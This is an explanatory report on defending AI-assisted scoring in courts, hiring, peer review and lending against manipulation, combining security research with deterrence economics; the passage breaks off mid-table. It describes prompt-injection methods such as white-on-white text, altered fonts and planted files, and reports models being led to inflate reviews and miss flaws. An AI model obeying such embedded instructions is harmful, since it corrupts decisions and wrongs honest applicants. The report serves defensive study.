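# Deterrence and hardening against the manipulation of AI-assisted decisions

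## What are deterrence and hardening, and what do they protect?

Many institutions, including some courts, employers, academic conferences, lenders and search services, now use AI systems to score, rank or summarise the documents people submit, and some of those people try to rig the result. One method that needs almost no skill is to type a line in white letters on a white page, instructing any AI system that processes the document to judge it favourably. A person who opens the file won't see the line, but software that extracts the text for a language model (an AI system that reads and produces text) will pick it up, and the model may follow the instruction.

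An institution can respond by hardening its process, which means changing the technology or the procedure so that manipulation fails, becomes harder or does less harm. Examples include a program that strips out invisible text and a rule that a person must read every application before rejecting it. The institution can also use deterrence, which means catching and punishing people who attempt manipulation so that others expect the same and hold back.

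Both responses protect AI-assisted processes, meaning decision procedures in which an AI system reads, scores, ranks or summarises material before or instead of a person. They protect the accuracy of decisions, such as a lender's judgement of who will repay, and fairness to people who acted honestly, such as rival applicants or the other side in a lawsuit. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, quotes a Connecticut judge on the premise behind any court filing, that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". A hidden message breaks that premise, and the opposing party cannot respond to the message because it cannot see it.

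Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to change an AI system's output by means the institution would reject if it saw them. An applicant whose template happens to contain stray white text isn't manipulating the system, because the act isn't deliberate. Nor is a borrower who learns that lenders care about payment history and starts paying bills on time, because no lender would object to that way of changing a score. Some cases are less clear, such as a CV rewritten to echo every phrase of the job advertisement, which falls somewhere between paying bills on time and deliberately hiding white text. An institution that intends to punish manipulation has to say in advance which of these cases count.

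### Three kinds of manipulation

A hidden instruction is text placed in a document for an AI system to obey and for human readers to miss. The crudest way to hide it is to make the text white. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, describes comments in a web page's code that don't appear on the displayed page but stay in the raw text a model receives, and altered fonts that show readers one set of characters while software extracts another. All of these methods exploit differences between what a person sees and what software reads in the same document.

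Hidden instructions are one form of prompt injection, which means getting an AI model to treat text in its input as a command. This works because language models cannot reliably tell the content of a document from instructions embedded in it, as *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) explains. The instructions are hidden to keep people from noticing them. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) gives the example of a student whose homework goes to an AI grader. An instruction in black letters can also mislead the grader, but the student uses white because a human might also look. In *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) saw the hidden prompts in research papers as an obvious extension of a trick that job applicants had already used on CV-sorting software.

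Other manipulators submit false or inflated features instead of giving the system instructions. A feature is any piece of information that a scoring system uses, such as income, years of experience or the presence of a keyword. The system then works as its designers intended, but on bad data. In August 2026 the trade publication Search Engine Journal compared hidden instructions with the white-on-white keywords that website owners once used to climb Google's rankings. Both are concealed, but the keywords pad the evidence used to rank a page, while an instruction is meant to dictate the conclusion. A scanner that compares the visible page with the extracted text will find a hidden instruction, but it will miss an invented salary that is in plain view. Somebody has to check the salary against a payslip.

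The remaining kind is content planted where an AI system will later find it, so the manipulator need not submit anything to the institution. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a researcher shared a file, disguised as a company's policy on meetings, to a victim's online drive. The file contained a 300-word instruction in white, size-one type, which took effect when the victim asked ChatGPT to summarise a meeting. Content can also be planted on web pages for a search service that summarises what it finds. The person who plants it may be a stranger to everyone who relies on the summary, and may not know which systems will read it.

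### From attempt to sanction

After someone chooses to manipulate an AI-assisted decision, they may make the attempt, the attempt may succeed and cause harm, and it may then be detected, traced to a person and punished. These are separate events, and each can happen without the next.

Attempts at manipulation often fail. *Publish to Perish* (2025) took a hidden prompt from a real research paper, added it to other papers and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, review them five times. The reviews still mentioned negatives, although the prompt asked for none, and they were positive with or without it. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* cites a success rate of 98.6% across different language models, but hidden prompts made no difference in its author's own test when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. These results are largely compatible, because success depends on the model, the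 wording of the injected prompt and what the institution asks the model to do. A count of attempts is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions went wrong.

A successful manipulation may do no harm if a person later reads the document and reaches an independent view, or if the AI system's score carries little weight. The risk is that people rely on the output. *PhantomLint* (2025), which proposes a detector for hidden prompts, notes that such attacks degrade the decisions of people who work with AI assistance as well as those of fully automatic systems.

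Manipulation can be detected before it does harm, afterwards, or not at all. Detection may happen by luck or through inspection (also called an audit), in which an institution checks submissions for manipulation at random or on suspicion. Every method of detection risks false accusation, which means flagging or punishing somebody who did not manipulate anything.

Attribution means establishing who made a manipulation attempt, well enough to act on it. Detecting the attempt does not by itself establish this. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, the finance commentator Rich Turrin describes finding hidden instructions in a published report on bank deposits. He concluded that the organisation named as the report's author was as surprised as he was, and pointed to the marketing agencies that format such reports. Attribution can be even harder when hidden instructions spread between documents.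 Willison (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word in which the assistant copies hidden instructions from a source document into whatever the user is drafting, so the new document spreads them under the name of someone who did nothing wrong.

The sanction comes last, and might be a rejected paper, a fine, a ban or the loss of a professional licence. Its severity is how much it harms the person punished, so the same fine can be severe for one person and trivial for another. Its certainty is the probability that an attempt ends in a sanction, which depends on detection, attribution and enforcement together. Suppose an institution detects half of all attempts, traces half of those to a person and acts on half of the traced cases. Seven in eight attempts then go unpunished, although no single step looks especially weak. The expected sanction is certainty multiplied by severity,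 and a calculating manipulator would weigh it against the hoped-for gain.

Hardening and penalties take hold at different points.

| Link | What hardening does | What penalties do |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Discourages it, if people expect to fail | Discourage it, if people expect punishment |
| Success | Blocks it or makes it rarer | Nothing directly |
| Harm | Limits it, for instance through human review | Nothing directly, though a fine may pay for repairs |
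| Detection | Supplies filters and scanners that catch material on arrival | Depend on it |
| Attribution | Works without it | Depend on it |
| Sanction | Works without it | Impose the cost |

Penalties come at the end of the sequence, usually after any damage is done. They prevent manipulation mainly by leading other people, or the same person next time, to expect a penalty. A ban is a partial exception, because it keeps the banned person out even if it deters nobody else. Failed attempts can also be penalized. The Connecticut court whose judge Koebler quotes did not use AI on its filings, so the hidden text had no AI to influence, but the judge still issued a sanctions decision.

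Deterrence and hardening both use detection. For hardening, a filter only needs to delete invisible text. To punish whoever inserted the text, the institution must also keep the original file, record where it came from and be ready to show that the text was inserted deliberately.

### Denial and punishment

The idea that defences can discourage an attack as well as stop it comes from Cold War strategy. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote about it in 1959 and 1960, and his book *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) brought deterrence and defence into a single framework. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation. Deterrence by denial relies on "having the capability to deny the other party any gains", in Snyder's words as quoted in Rushby's *An introduction to deterrence by denial* (2025). Snyder had in mind armies strong enough to stop an invader from taking territory,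 in contrast to nuclear weapons that could only avenge the loss. He accepted that the two overlap, and Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* quotes his remark that no "absolutely sharp distinction" between them is possible.

Snyder, again quoted by Yamashita, also distinguishes defence, which reduces an enemy's capability, from deterrence, which works on the enemy's intentions. Hardening can do both. A filter that removes hidden text reduces what manipulators can achieve whether or not they know about it, but it changes their intentions only if they do. Rushby cites the strategist Paul Davis, who makes this awareness part of the definition by requiring that the adversary *see* a credible capability to prevent the gains. An institution that hardens its process secretly will therefore stop some attempts but discourage none, while one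 that publishes every detail of its filters helps people get round them. A sensible course is to announce that checks exist and keep their workings private.

*Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) explains that denial makes aggression more likely to fail, while punishment increases the harm the aggressor suffers for it. Denial can deter because an attempt that takes effort may not be worth making if it will probably fail. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, by the political scientist Joseph Nye (2017), adds that good defences use up an attacker's time and resources. This reasoning applies only partly to AI-assisted processes. Breaking into a guarded network can take months, but adding a line of white text to a document takes a minute, and someone who loses nothing by failing may as well try even when success is unlikely. Hardening discourages such a person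 much less than it would a burglar or a general, unless failure also brings a penalty.

When an institution protects one target, discouraged manipulators may move to another target or method, which is called displacement. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* likens denial to securing a car, which makes thieves more likely to turn to easier targets. Securing the car helps its owner but may not reduce theft on the street as a whole.

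Strategists disagree about which form deserves more trust. Rushby reports that Michael Mazarr and Lawrence Freedman both consider denial more reliable, Freedman because it leaves the defender in control if the threat has to be carried out. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* disagrees about cyberspace, arguing that holding offenders to account would add to deterrence there. These arguments are chiefly about states and armed forces, whereas a conference programme committee faces many small offenders, most of whom have signed their names, under rules it wrote itself. Nye's comparison with ordinary crime fits a committee better. Nuclear deterrence aimed to prevent every use, but governments deter crime imperfectly and expect some of it to continue.

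Nye also explains that, because nobody could mount an effective defence against nuclear attack, strategists came to use "deterrence" to mean punishment. This usage is convenient where hardening already has its own name. "Deterrence" alone then refers to the prospect of punishment, and "deterrence by denial" refers to the discouraging effect of hardening.

### What punishment depends on

A filter works the same way on every file, whoever sent it. Nye makes the same point about cyber defence, which he calls indifferent to attribution. Punishment depends heavily on who the manipulator is. It works only if the institution can identify the manipulator, the manipulator has something to lose, and someone with the power to impose the sanction can reach them.

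A practising lawyer who hides an instruction in a court filing meets all three conditions, because the lawyer's name is on the document, the lawyer could lose a licence and a reputation, and the court has authority over everyone who appears before it. Other manipulators may fail any one of these conditions. The author of an anonymous web page written to mislead a search service may have plenty to lose and live within reach of the law, but nobody knows whom to punish. A litigant with no money and no professional standing may be known to the court but judgment-proof, which means having too few assets, or too little else to lose, for a sanction to have much effect. A company may trace a fraudulent application to a named person in a country whose authorities will not act on its complaint.

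Writers on other kinds of attack describe the same obstacles. Nye thinks threats of retaliation are less effective in cyberspace because the attacker's identity and what the defender can hold at risk are both uncertain. Trager and Zagorcheva's *Deterring Terrorism* sets out the sceptics' case that punishment cannot deter terrorists, who may be willing to die and who "lack a return address". Most job applicants, by contrast, fear losses far smaller than death. All three conditions are also matters of degree. Nye says this of attribution, and observes that attackers can never be sure how good the other side's forensics are, so even imperfect identification may deter some of them.

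An institution that cannot punish a manipulator can sometimes turn to a gatekeeper, a third party such as a law firm or online platform that can block misconduct and be held responsible for it. How much this helps probably depends on whether the manipulator is anonymous, has nothing to lose or is abroad, and each of these cases tests a different condition.

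## How much manipulation can technical hardening stop?

When an institution cannot punish a manipulator, it has to rely on hardening. Hardening works very well against text that people cannot see. It is less reliable against visible instructions, and it does little against false claims.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem before. Many websites keep their records in databases and query them in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, someone types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command, which can expose or alter everything stored there. Programmers largely solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so the database never treats the text as a command.

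*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains why language models have no equivalent remedy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published the analysis, by David C, a technical director there, in December 2025. For example, a recruiter's system gives the model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV itself. The model receives both as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). It has no built-in boundary between the instruction and the material it should assess. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instruction, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

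David C therefore prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone with fewer powers tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so its users can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. If they cannot tolerate the remaining risk, they may need to do the job without a language model. This argument is good reason to doubt any claim that a product can stop prompt injection completely. An institution can't use it to estimate how often injection will succeed, because that depends on the defences in place.

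### Removing text that people cannot see

The easiest defence is to clean the document before a model reads it. SCImago Lab, a research group known for its journal rankings, recommends removing comments, metadata (information about the file stored within it) and suspicious formatting. A stricter method is to turn every page into an image and give the model only the words that text-recognition software finds there. This removes white text on a white page. It also defeats altered fonts, because the software reads the shapes on the page. Very faint or tiny letters may survive, so the program also needs to ignore text below a minimum size or contrast.

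This method has two drawbacks. Text recognition makes mistakes, particularly in tables and equations, and some invisible text is legitimate, such as the image descriptions that authors add for blind readers. Deleting such text loses a little information, but an institution that rejects a document for containing it falsely accuses its author of manipulation.

Experiments with simulated peer review suggest that hidden text can manipulate AI reviewers without this defence. In 2026 the medical journal JAMA Network Open published a study in which, according to Journal Metrics, researchers hid instructions in manuscript files and tested how leading commercial models reviewed them. The preprint *Invisible Text Injection* describes what appears to be the same experiment, run in May 2025. It tested three commercial models with three ways of asking for a review and four versions of a manuscript, each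 with and without invisible text, for 72 conditions in all. The preprint reports an effect of nearly 100% for the invisible text, and the models also became significantly worse at detecting scientific flaws. That loss may matter more to an editor than inflated praise, because an editor who discounts an enthusiastic review still won't learn from it about the flaws it missed.

Other results are harder to interpret. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated* (2025) found that hidden prompts could raise acceptance to 100%, but many models already recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time, so for them the increase was less than five percentage points. For a journal using one of these models, that high baseline is a bigger problem than hidden text. *Publish to Perish* found no effect on GPT-4o's reviews. An institution can't tell from these studies how vulnerable its own combination of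 model and instructions is, but this matters much less if it strips out invisible text.

### Filters, labels and training

Stripping does not remove an instruction in ordinary black type. To catch one, an institution can add a filter, a program that looks for signs of prompt injection and blocks the text or raises an alert. The simplest filters search for known phrases, and David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. More advanced filters are small AI models trained on examples of attacks. They recognise more variations but still rely mainly on wording, so they may flag an honest paper on computer security that quotes an injection to study it.

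Developers can also try to make the main model ignore embedded commands. Marking where the untrusted text begins and ends, or repeating the real task after it, costs very little. Training the model on examples of injections takes money and expertise, so most courts and employers will get such training only as part of a model they buy.

Many of these defences performed very well when their inventors tested them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They argued that earlier tests had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. They instead used adaptive attackers, which keep changing their approach in response to the defence. Some were automated search programs with a lot of computing power, and others were people in an online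 competition with more than 500 participants.

Attack success rates were near zero in the original evaluations of most of the 12 defences. Adaptive attacks later succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and none proved robust.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording or labels in the model's input | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
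| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% for one, 100% for two |
| Filters | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Secret checks that attackers supposedly don't know about | 2 | 76% for one, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked; the other failed every time |

Testing a defence against only a fixed set of attacks can be misleading, as the results for marking untrusted text show. David C cites Microsoft's work on such marking as a way to make prompt injection harder. Nasr and colleagues found that a standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this kind of marking, while their adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Marking does stop people who use familiar attacks, so it can make injection harder even though the adaptive attack usually succeeds.

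These percentages don't transfer directly to CVs or court filings. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules, and the tests varied too much to rank the defences. The automated attackers also had advantages that a job applicant lacks, such as seeing a filter's confidence score for each verdict. But the people in the competition had only limited information, and collectively they still succeeded in every scenario. On a subset of scenarios that allowed a direct comparison, automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

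A filter's usefulness therefore depends on who is trying to get past it. Filters catch attempts such as copying a well-known sentence from social media, and Nasr and colleagues accept that they are useful against unsophisticated attacks. A skilled person with time to adapt will probably get through. Many of the texts that got past the filters did not look harmful, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many innocent documents.

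### Isolating untrusted text and limiting the system

A different approach is to assume that some injections will work and design the system to limit what they can do. David C recommends safeguards made of ordinary software, which follows fixed rules that injected text cannot change. One such rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more permissions than that person. A stranger who emails a company has no right to open its files, so a model processing the email should not be able to open them either.

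David C identifies a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this kind of design. Their system, CaMeL, divides the work between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a plan, as a short program, before the second reads the untrusted documents. The second extracts information from the documents but cannot act. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks the source of each piece of information, and checks each action against a set of rules.

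Suppose a recruiter asks such a system to find each applicant's years of experience and send a manager the names of the five most experienced. The system makes its plan before it opens any CV, so an instruction in a CV cannot add a step that emails the other applicants' details to a stranger. But the instruction might still make the reading model report that the applicant has 15 years of experience instead of five. Isolation protects the system's actions much better than its judgements, and in most AI-assisted processes a manipulator wants to change the judgement.

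The institution can reduce this problem by asking the language model only for narrow facts, such as dates of employment, and using ordinary software to produce the ranking. A date is easier to check than a general impression of quality. But many decisions can't be reduced to narrow facts. A conference cannot judge a paper's originality by filling in a form, and a lender that reduces every application to a few numbers may lose the details it wanted a language model to consider.

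Simpler limits also help. If the system assesses each application separately, text in one applicant's file cannot change another's score. If it can recommend an interview but cannot reject anyone, a manipulator can gain an undeserved interview but not a job. These limits work even when the institution does not know that an attack took place, but staff must do whatever the system is not allowed to do.

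### Human review

A reviewer who reads the document can judge it independently even without noticing the hidden text. This helps less if the reviewer sees the AI system's score first or reads its summary instead of the document.

Having people read applications takes time, which is usually what the institution hoped to save by using AI. If time is limited, reading every application that is about to succeed, plus a random sample of the rest, is better than reading only the borderline cases. Reading only those would miss a successful manipulator whose score is far above the borderline, as well as an honest applicant whom inflated scores have pushed far below it. For a job with 2,000 applicants and ten interviews, reading the ten leading applications takes little time. A lender that approves most of its applications would save much less time this way.

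### Success rates in 2026

Newer models seem to resist injection much better than the systems in *The Attacker Moves Second*, at least in their developers' own tests. Some developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, which report how they tested a model before release. According to figures Digital Applied (2026) takes from Anthropic's June system card, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that the new model resisted injection at least as well as Fable 5 in coding, tool use, screen control and web browsing.

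The same model can be safe in one setting and vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed against injections sent directly through chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content. CVs, manuscripts and web pages are all outside content, so an institution should pay more attention to the higher failure rate.

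Outside tests have produced mixed results. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark of 37 scenarios based on attacks from its public competitions, which it created with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 is its most robust model so far on this benchmark. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a commercial reason to publicise weaknesses, just as developers have a reason to publicise strengths. Even so, no leading provider appears to have eliminated the problem.

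These tests have a more serious limitation for an institution that uses AI to score documents, because most of them count harmful actions, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making an unintended payment. In its coding product, Anthropic combines a check on incoming material with a second check that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to defeat both. But a manipulator who wants a slightly better review isn't asking for a dangerous action, so the second check would have nothing to block. The peer-review experiments measured the right outcome, but on models from 2025. An institution that wants to know how often manipulation succeeds in its own system will have to plant test documents there and compare the scores.

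### Why a low success rate still matters

A low success rate offers less protection when people can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% success rate, this probability is 9.6% for ten attempts, 63% for 100, and 87% for 200. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% lowers the probability for 200 attempts to 18%.

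Real attempts are not fully independent. If they were, Opus 4.6's 17.8% success rate per attempt would make success almost certain well before the 200th attempt. VentureBeat reports a success rate of 78.6% after 200 attempts without safeguards, probably because some scenarios resist nearly every attack while others give way quickly. Assuming independence therefore tends to exaggerate the danger, but even with safeguards, 57.1% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts.

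An institution can make repeated attempts at manipulation harder by accepting one submission from each person and keeping the scores private. It can also log the model's inputs and outputs. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed attempts can give an early warning. These measures are weaker when the institution uses a commercial model that anyone can buy access to, because a manipulator can practise on that model elsewhere and submit only once. Practice is less useful if the institution keeps its filters and its instructions to the model secret, since the manipulator then has to guess part of the system.

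Repeated attempts can also come from many people trying once each. If 200 of 10,000 job applicants add an instruction for the AI and each has a 1% chance of success, two will succeed on average. The employer may be able to tolerate that, particularly if a person reads the leading applications. A search service has more to lose, because one planted page can affect the answers to everybody who asks about its subject. Anthropic gives the example of a malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the attack works, it compromises every AI agent that summarises the email.

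### What hardening cannot remove

Invisible text is the easiest kind of manipulation to remove because a program can delete it without deciding what it means or why it is there. Attackers will look for new ways to hide text, but an institution can block most of them by giving its models only an image of the page. This is cheap enough that institutions have little excuse not to do it, whatever their legal duties.

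Manipulation in visible content is harder to stop because honest and dishonest documents can look alike. An instruction addressed openly to an AI reviewer is fairly easy to recognise. But if a manuscript repeatedly calls its findings groundbreaking, its authors might be trying to influence the model, or they might simply be proud of their work. Developers can reduce the effect by training models to give less weight to such language, and the institution can ask for evidence instead of adjectives. Neither method clearly separates manipulation from ordinary self-promotion.

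Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could be deceived by faked facts, because a made-up degree is data. Software can catch some contradictions, such as two full-time jobs with overlapping dates, but a careful liar will avoid them. The institution has to compare claims with records the applicant doesn't control, such as a university's degree records or an employer's payroll. If those records are available electronically, software can check every applicant. Otherwise, somebody has to make enquiries, and the institution must choose which claims to audit.

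## When is a penalty enough to make manipulation not worth trying?

An institution that cannot check every claim can still threaten to punish the people it catches lying. The threat works only if people considering a lie expect to lose more from the punishment than they hope to gain from the lie. Most economic work on this question starts from Gary Becker's model in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974).

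### Offending as a choice

Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect it to leave them better off than anything else they could do with their time and resources. He applies this to tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery. In this model, offenders can have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits. A job applicant who would probably get an interview anyway has much less to gain by cheating than one who would otherwise miss out.

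Suppose an offence brings an income of *Y*, the probability of conviction is *p*, and conviction costs the offender the equivalent of *f* in money. *U* stands for utility, a measure of how much the person values an outcome. The expected utility of the offence is then

EU = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

The offender ends up with *Y* minus the punishment *f* with probability *p*, and otherwise keeps all of *Y*. Raising either *p* or *f* makes the offence less attractive.

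Whether a higher chance of punishment or a harsher penalty deters more depends on the person's attitude to risk. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 and a 20% chance of losing $500 both cost $100 on average, so they are equally bad for a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average. A risk-averse person fears the rarer, larger loss more, and someone who enjoys risk fears it less. People with experience of the courts commonly believed that certainty deters more than severity, but in Becker's model this is true only for offenders who enjoy risk.

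Becker says his model requires only that people commit fewer offences when they expect to gain less from offending. They don't need perfect knowledge or rapid calculation. He also leaves room for conscience by counting a person's willingness to break the law among the influences on the choice. Many applicants would never hide an instruction in a CV, however likely they were to get away with it, and an employer needs no penalty to stop them.

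### The condition for deterrence

Manipulation often fails, so a version of the model for manipulation has to include the chance of success. It uses five quantities:

- *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- *b* is what success is worth to the manipulator, beyond what honesty would have brought.
- *c* is the cost of trying, including money, effort and any guilt.
- *p* is the certainty of a sanction.
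- *F* is its severity.

On average, an attempt brings in *s* × *b*, costs *c* whether or not it works, and costs *p* × *F* in punishment. A risk-neutral person therefore attempts manipulation when

*s* × *b* − *c* > *p* × *F*

The left side is the expected profit before any punishment, and the right side is the expected sanction. To deter the attempt, the institution needs *p* to be at least (*s* × *b* − *c*) / *F*.

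Hardening changes the left side. A filter lowers *s*, and requiring applicants to supply payslips raises *c*, because forging a payslip takes effort. Penalties change the right side, where the institution can raise *p* by inspecting more submissions and keeping better records, and *F* by choosing a harsher sanction. George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970, reprinted 1974) describes similar options for ordinary crime. A government can change the penalties, the chance of detection and some of the offender's costs, for instance by making banknotes harder to counterfeit. Potential victims can also lower the chance of success, which is why Fort Knox, the American gold store, is harder to break into than a liquor store.

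Suppose an AI system scores bids for a building contract, and a firm that would otherwise lose is considering hiding an instruction to the AI in its bid. The contract would bring the firm a profit of $100,000. The instruction has a 30% chance of working, a consultant would charge $500 to write it, and the penalty would cost the firm $50,000. The expected profit before any penalty is 0.3 × 100,000 − 500, or $29,500. Dividing this by $50,000 gives 0.59, so the firm will be deterred only if it expects at least a 59% chance of being penalized.

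Few institutions are likely to reach a 0.59 certainty of punishment. If detection, attribution and enforcement each succeed half the time, the certainty is only 0.125, so the expected penalty is $6,250 and the firm would go ahead. To reach 0.59, the institution would have to raise all three rates to about 84%. But if hardening cuts the manipulation's chance of success to 10%, the expected profit falls to $9,500 and a certainty of 0.19 is enough. The institution could reach that by raising the three rates to 58%.

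The certainty needed to deter this firm varies widely with the chance of success and the size of the penalty:

| Chance of success | Penalty of $25,000 | Penalty of $50,000 | Penalty of $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Impossible (above 100%) | 59% | 12% |
| 10% | 38% | 19% | 4% |
| 5% | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| 1% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |

Without a penalty, the attempt would be worthwhile unless hardening cut the chance of success to 0.5%. If the firm could write the instruction itself in a minute, at almost no cost, the attempt would be worthwhile even at 0.5%.

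These quantities are all the manipulator's own estimates, which may be wrong. An author who believes hidden prompts work may insert one even if the reviewing model ignores it. Publicising such failures can therefore discourage attempts without changing the system or the penalty.

The condition also assumes that the institution punishes failed attempts. If it punishes only successful ones, the expected sanction falls to *s* × *p* × *F*. For the building firm that is at most $15,000, which is too little to deter it even if every success is punished. The institution should therefore forbid attempts and punish them without waiting for proof that they changed a decision.

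Penalties also make repeated attempts riskier. The chance of at least one conviction grows with each offence, as Stigler points out, just as the chance of at least one success does. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being punished, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of being punished at least once. Stigler adds that the authorities learn more about an offender's habits with each arrest, so a criminal has good reason to make a few attempts for large sums. None of this affects a manipulator who practises privately on a commercial model and submits once.

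### High fines with rare detection

A small chance of a large fine can carry the same expected sanction as a large chance of a small fine, and it should cost less to enforce. Catching people takes inspectors, investigators and hearings, but a larger fine costs almost nothing extra to impose. Becker shows that if offenders are risk-neutral, a government can lower the probability of conviction, raise the fine in proportion and have the same number of offences at a lower cost. By this reasoning, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. A 1% chance of losing $2.95 million would deter the building firm as much as a 59% chance of losing $50,000.

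The argument is even stronger if offenders are risk-averse, because they fear a rare, enormous fine more than a frequent, small one that costs the same on average. Becker thinks the saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to combine severe punishments with a low chance of capture.

Becker favours fines because they transfer money from the offender to somebody else, whereas prison requires guards and buildings and takes up the prisoner's time. Many institutions that assess people with AI cannot fine anyone. A conference can ban an author and an employer can withdraw an offer, but each then loses any good work that person would have done.

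Even where fines are available, there are good reasons not to make them enormous. *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) surveys the research that followed Becker, including several complications that weaken his argument. The simplest is that people cannot pay more than they have. If the building firm has only $20,000 in assets, a fine of $2.95 million costs it $20,000. At a 30% chance of success, even certain punishment would not then deter the firm. This problem is common, and Becker cites a study in which about half of the people convicted of minor offences could not pay their fines.

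Risk aversion makes huge fines more frightening, but it is also a reason against them, because the fear itself harms anyone who might have to pay. Economists usually apply this point to people who commit the offence, some of whom may have good reasons. With manipulation, the stronger concern is for honest people who fear being punished by mistake. An author whose word processor leaves invisible characters in a file may decide not to submit to a conference that imposes lifetime bans for hidden text.

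False accusations weaken deterrence as well. If an honest person faces a probability *q* of punishment, manipulation raises the risk only from *q* to *p*, and the effective deterrent is (*p* − *q*) × *F*. With a *q* of 0.05, the *p* needed to deter the building firm rises from 0.59 to 0.64. Stigler likewise writes that convicting innocent people encourages crime. A higher fine does not correct these mistakes, and it makes each one more harmful.

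Finally, many people think it unfair to ruin one offender for something that 99 others got away with. This can defeat the policy, because the people who have to impose the penalty may refuse. Becker recognises that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. If a conference committee doubles the length of its bans but imposes them half as often, the expected sanction stays the same. A committee that is unwilling to end a student's career over a line of white text would deter more people with a one-year ban that it enforces.

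These objections are strongest against extreme penalties. Many institutions could increase a very low penalty without facing any of them. For example, if the only penalty for hiding an instruction in a paper is rejection, an author whose paper would have been rejected anyway loses nothing by trying.

### Keeping a reason not to do worse

A single harsh penalty for every kind of manipulation also gives people who manipulate anyway no reason to avoid the more serious kinds. In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. Discouraging more serious offences, which Stigler calls marginal deterrence, requires the expected penalty to rise with the seriousness of the offence.

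The same applies to someone who has already decided to lie on a loan application. If the lender permanently bans anyone who misstates their income by any amount, an applicant who is going to overstate it by $2,000 risks no greater penalty by overstating it by $50,000. The lender can avoid this by imposing a lighter penalty for smaller lies. It can also check large claims more carefully, so that larger lies are more likely to be punished even if the penalty is the same. Stigler observes that governments do this too, by more persistently pursuing people who commit larger crimes.

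Another reason to avoid very high penalties for minor manipulation is that they leave no room to punish worse manipulation more severely. If an institution imposes its largest penalty for a single line of hidden white text, it can't add anything for someone who also fabricates data.

Graded penalties can also encourage people to report themselves, which Polinsky and Shavell include among the extensions of the basic theory. An institution can set the sanction for people who come forward slightly below the expected sanction for those who stay silent. Offenders then have a reason to confess, while anyone still considering the offence faces almost the same expected sanction as before. For the building firm, with a certainty of 0.59 and a penalty of $50,000, the reduced sanction would be just under $29,500. The institution saves the cost of an investigation, and if the firm confesses before the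 contract is awarded, the manipulation does no harm.

### Punishing afterwards or preventing beforehand

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1984), compares two legal tools that differ in timing, much as penalties and hardening do. Liability makes people pay for harm after they cause it, while regulation makes them follow safety rules whether or not anyone gets hurt. Shavell wrote about accidents, and he identified four considerations that affect the choice between the two.

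| Consideration | Accidents | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Favours liability if the people creating the risk understand it better than the authorities do | Carries over only in a different form |
| Ability to pay | Favours regulation if those people could not pay for all the harm | Favours hardening if manipulators have few assets |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Favours regulation if they would probably escape | Favours hardening if the institution cannot identify manipulators |
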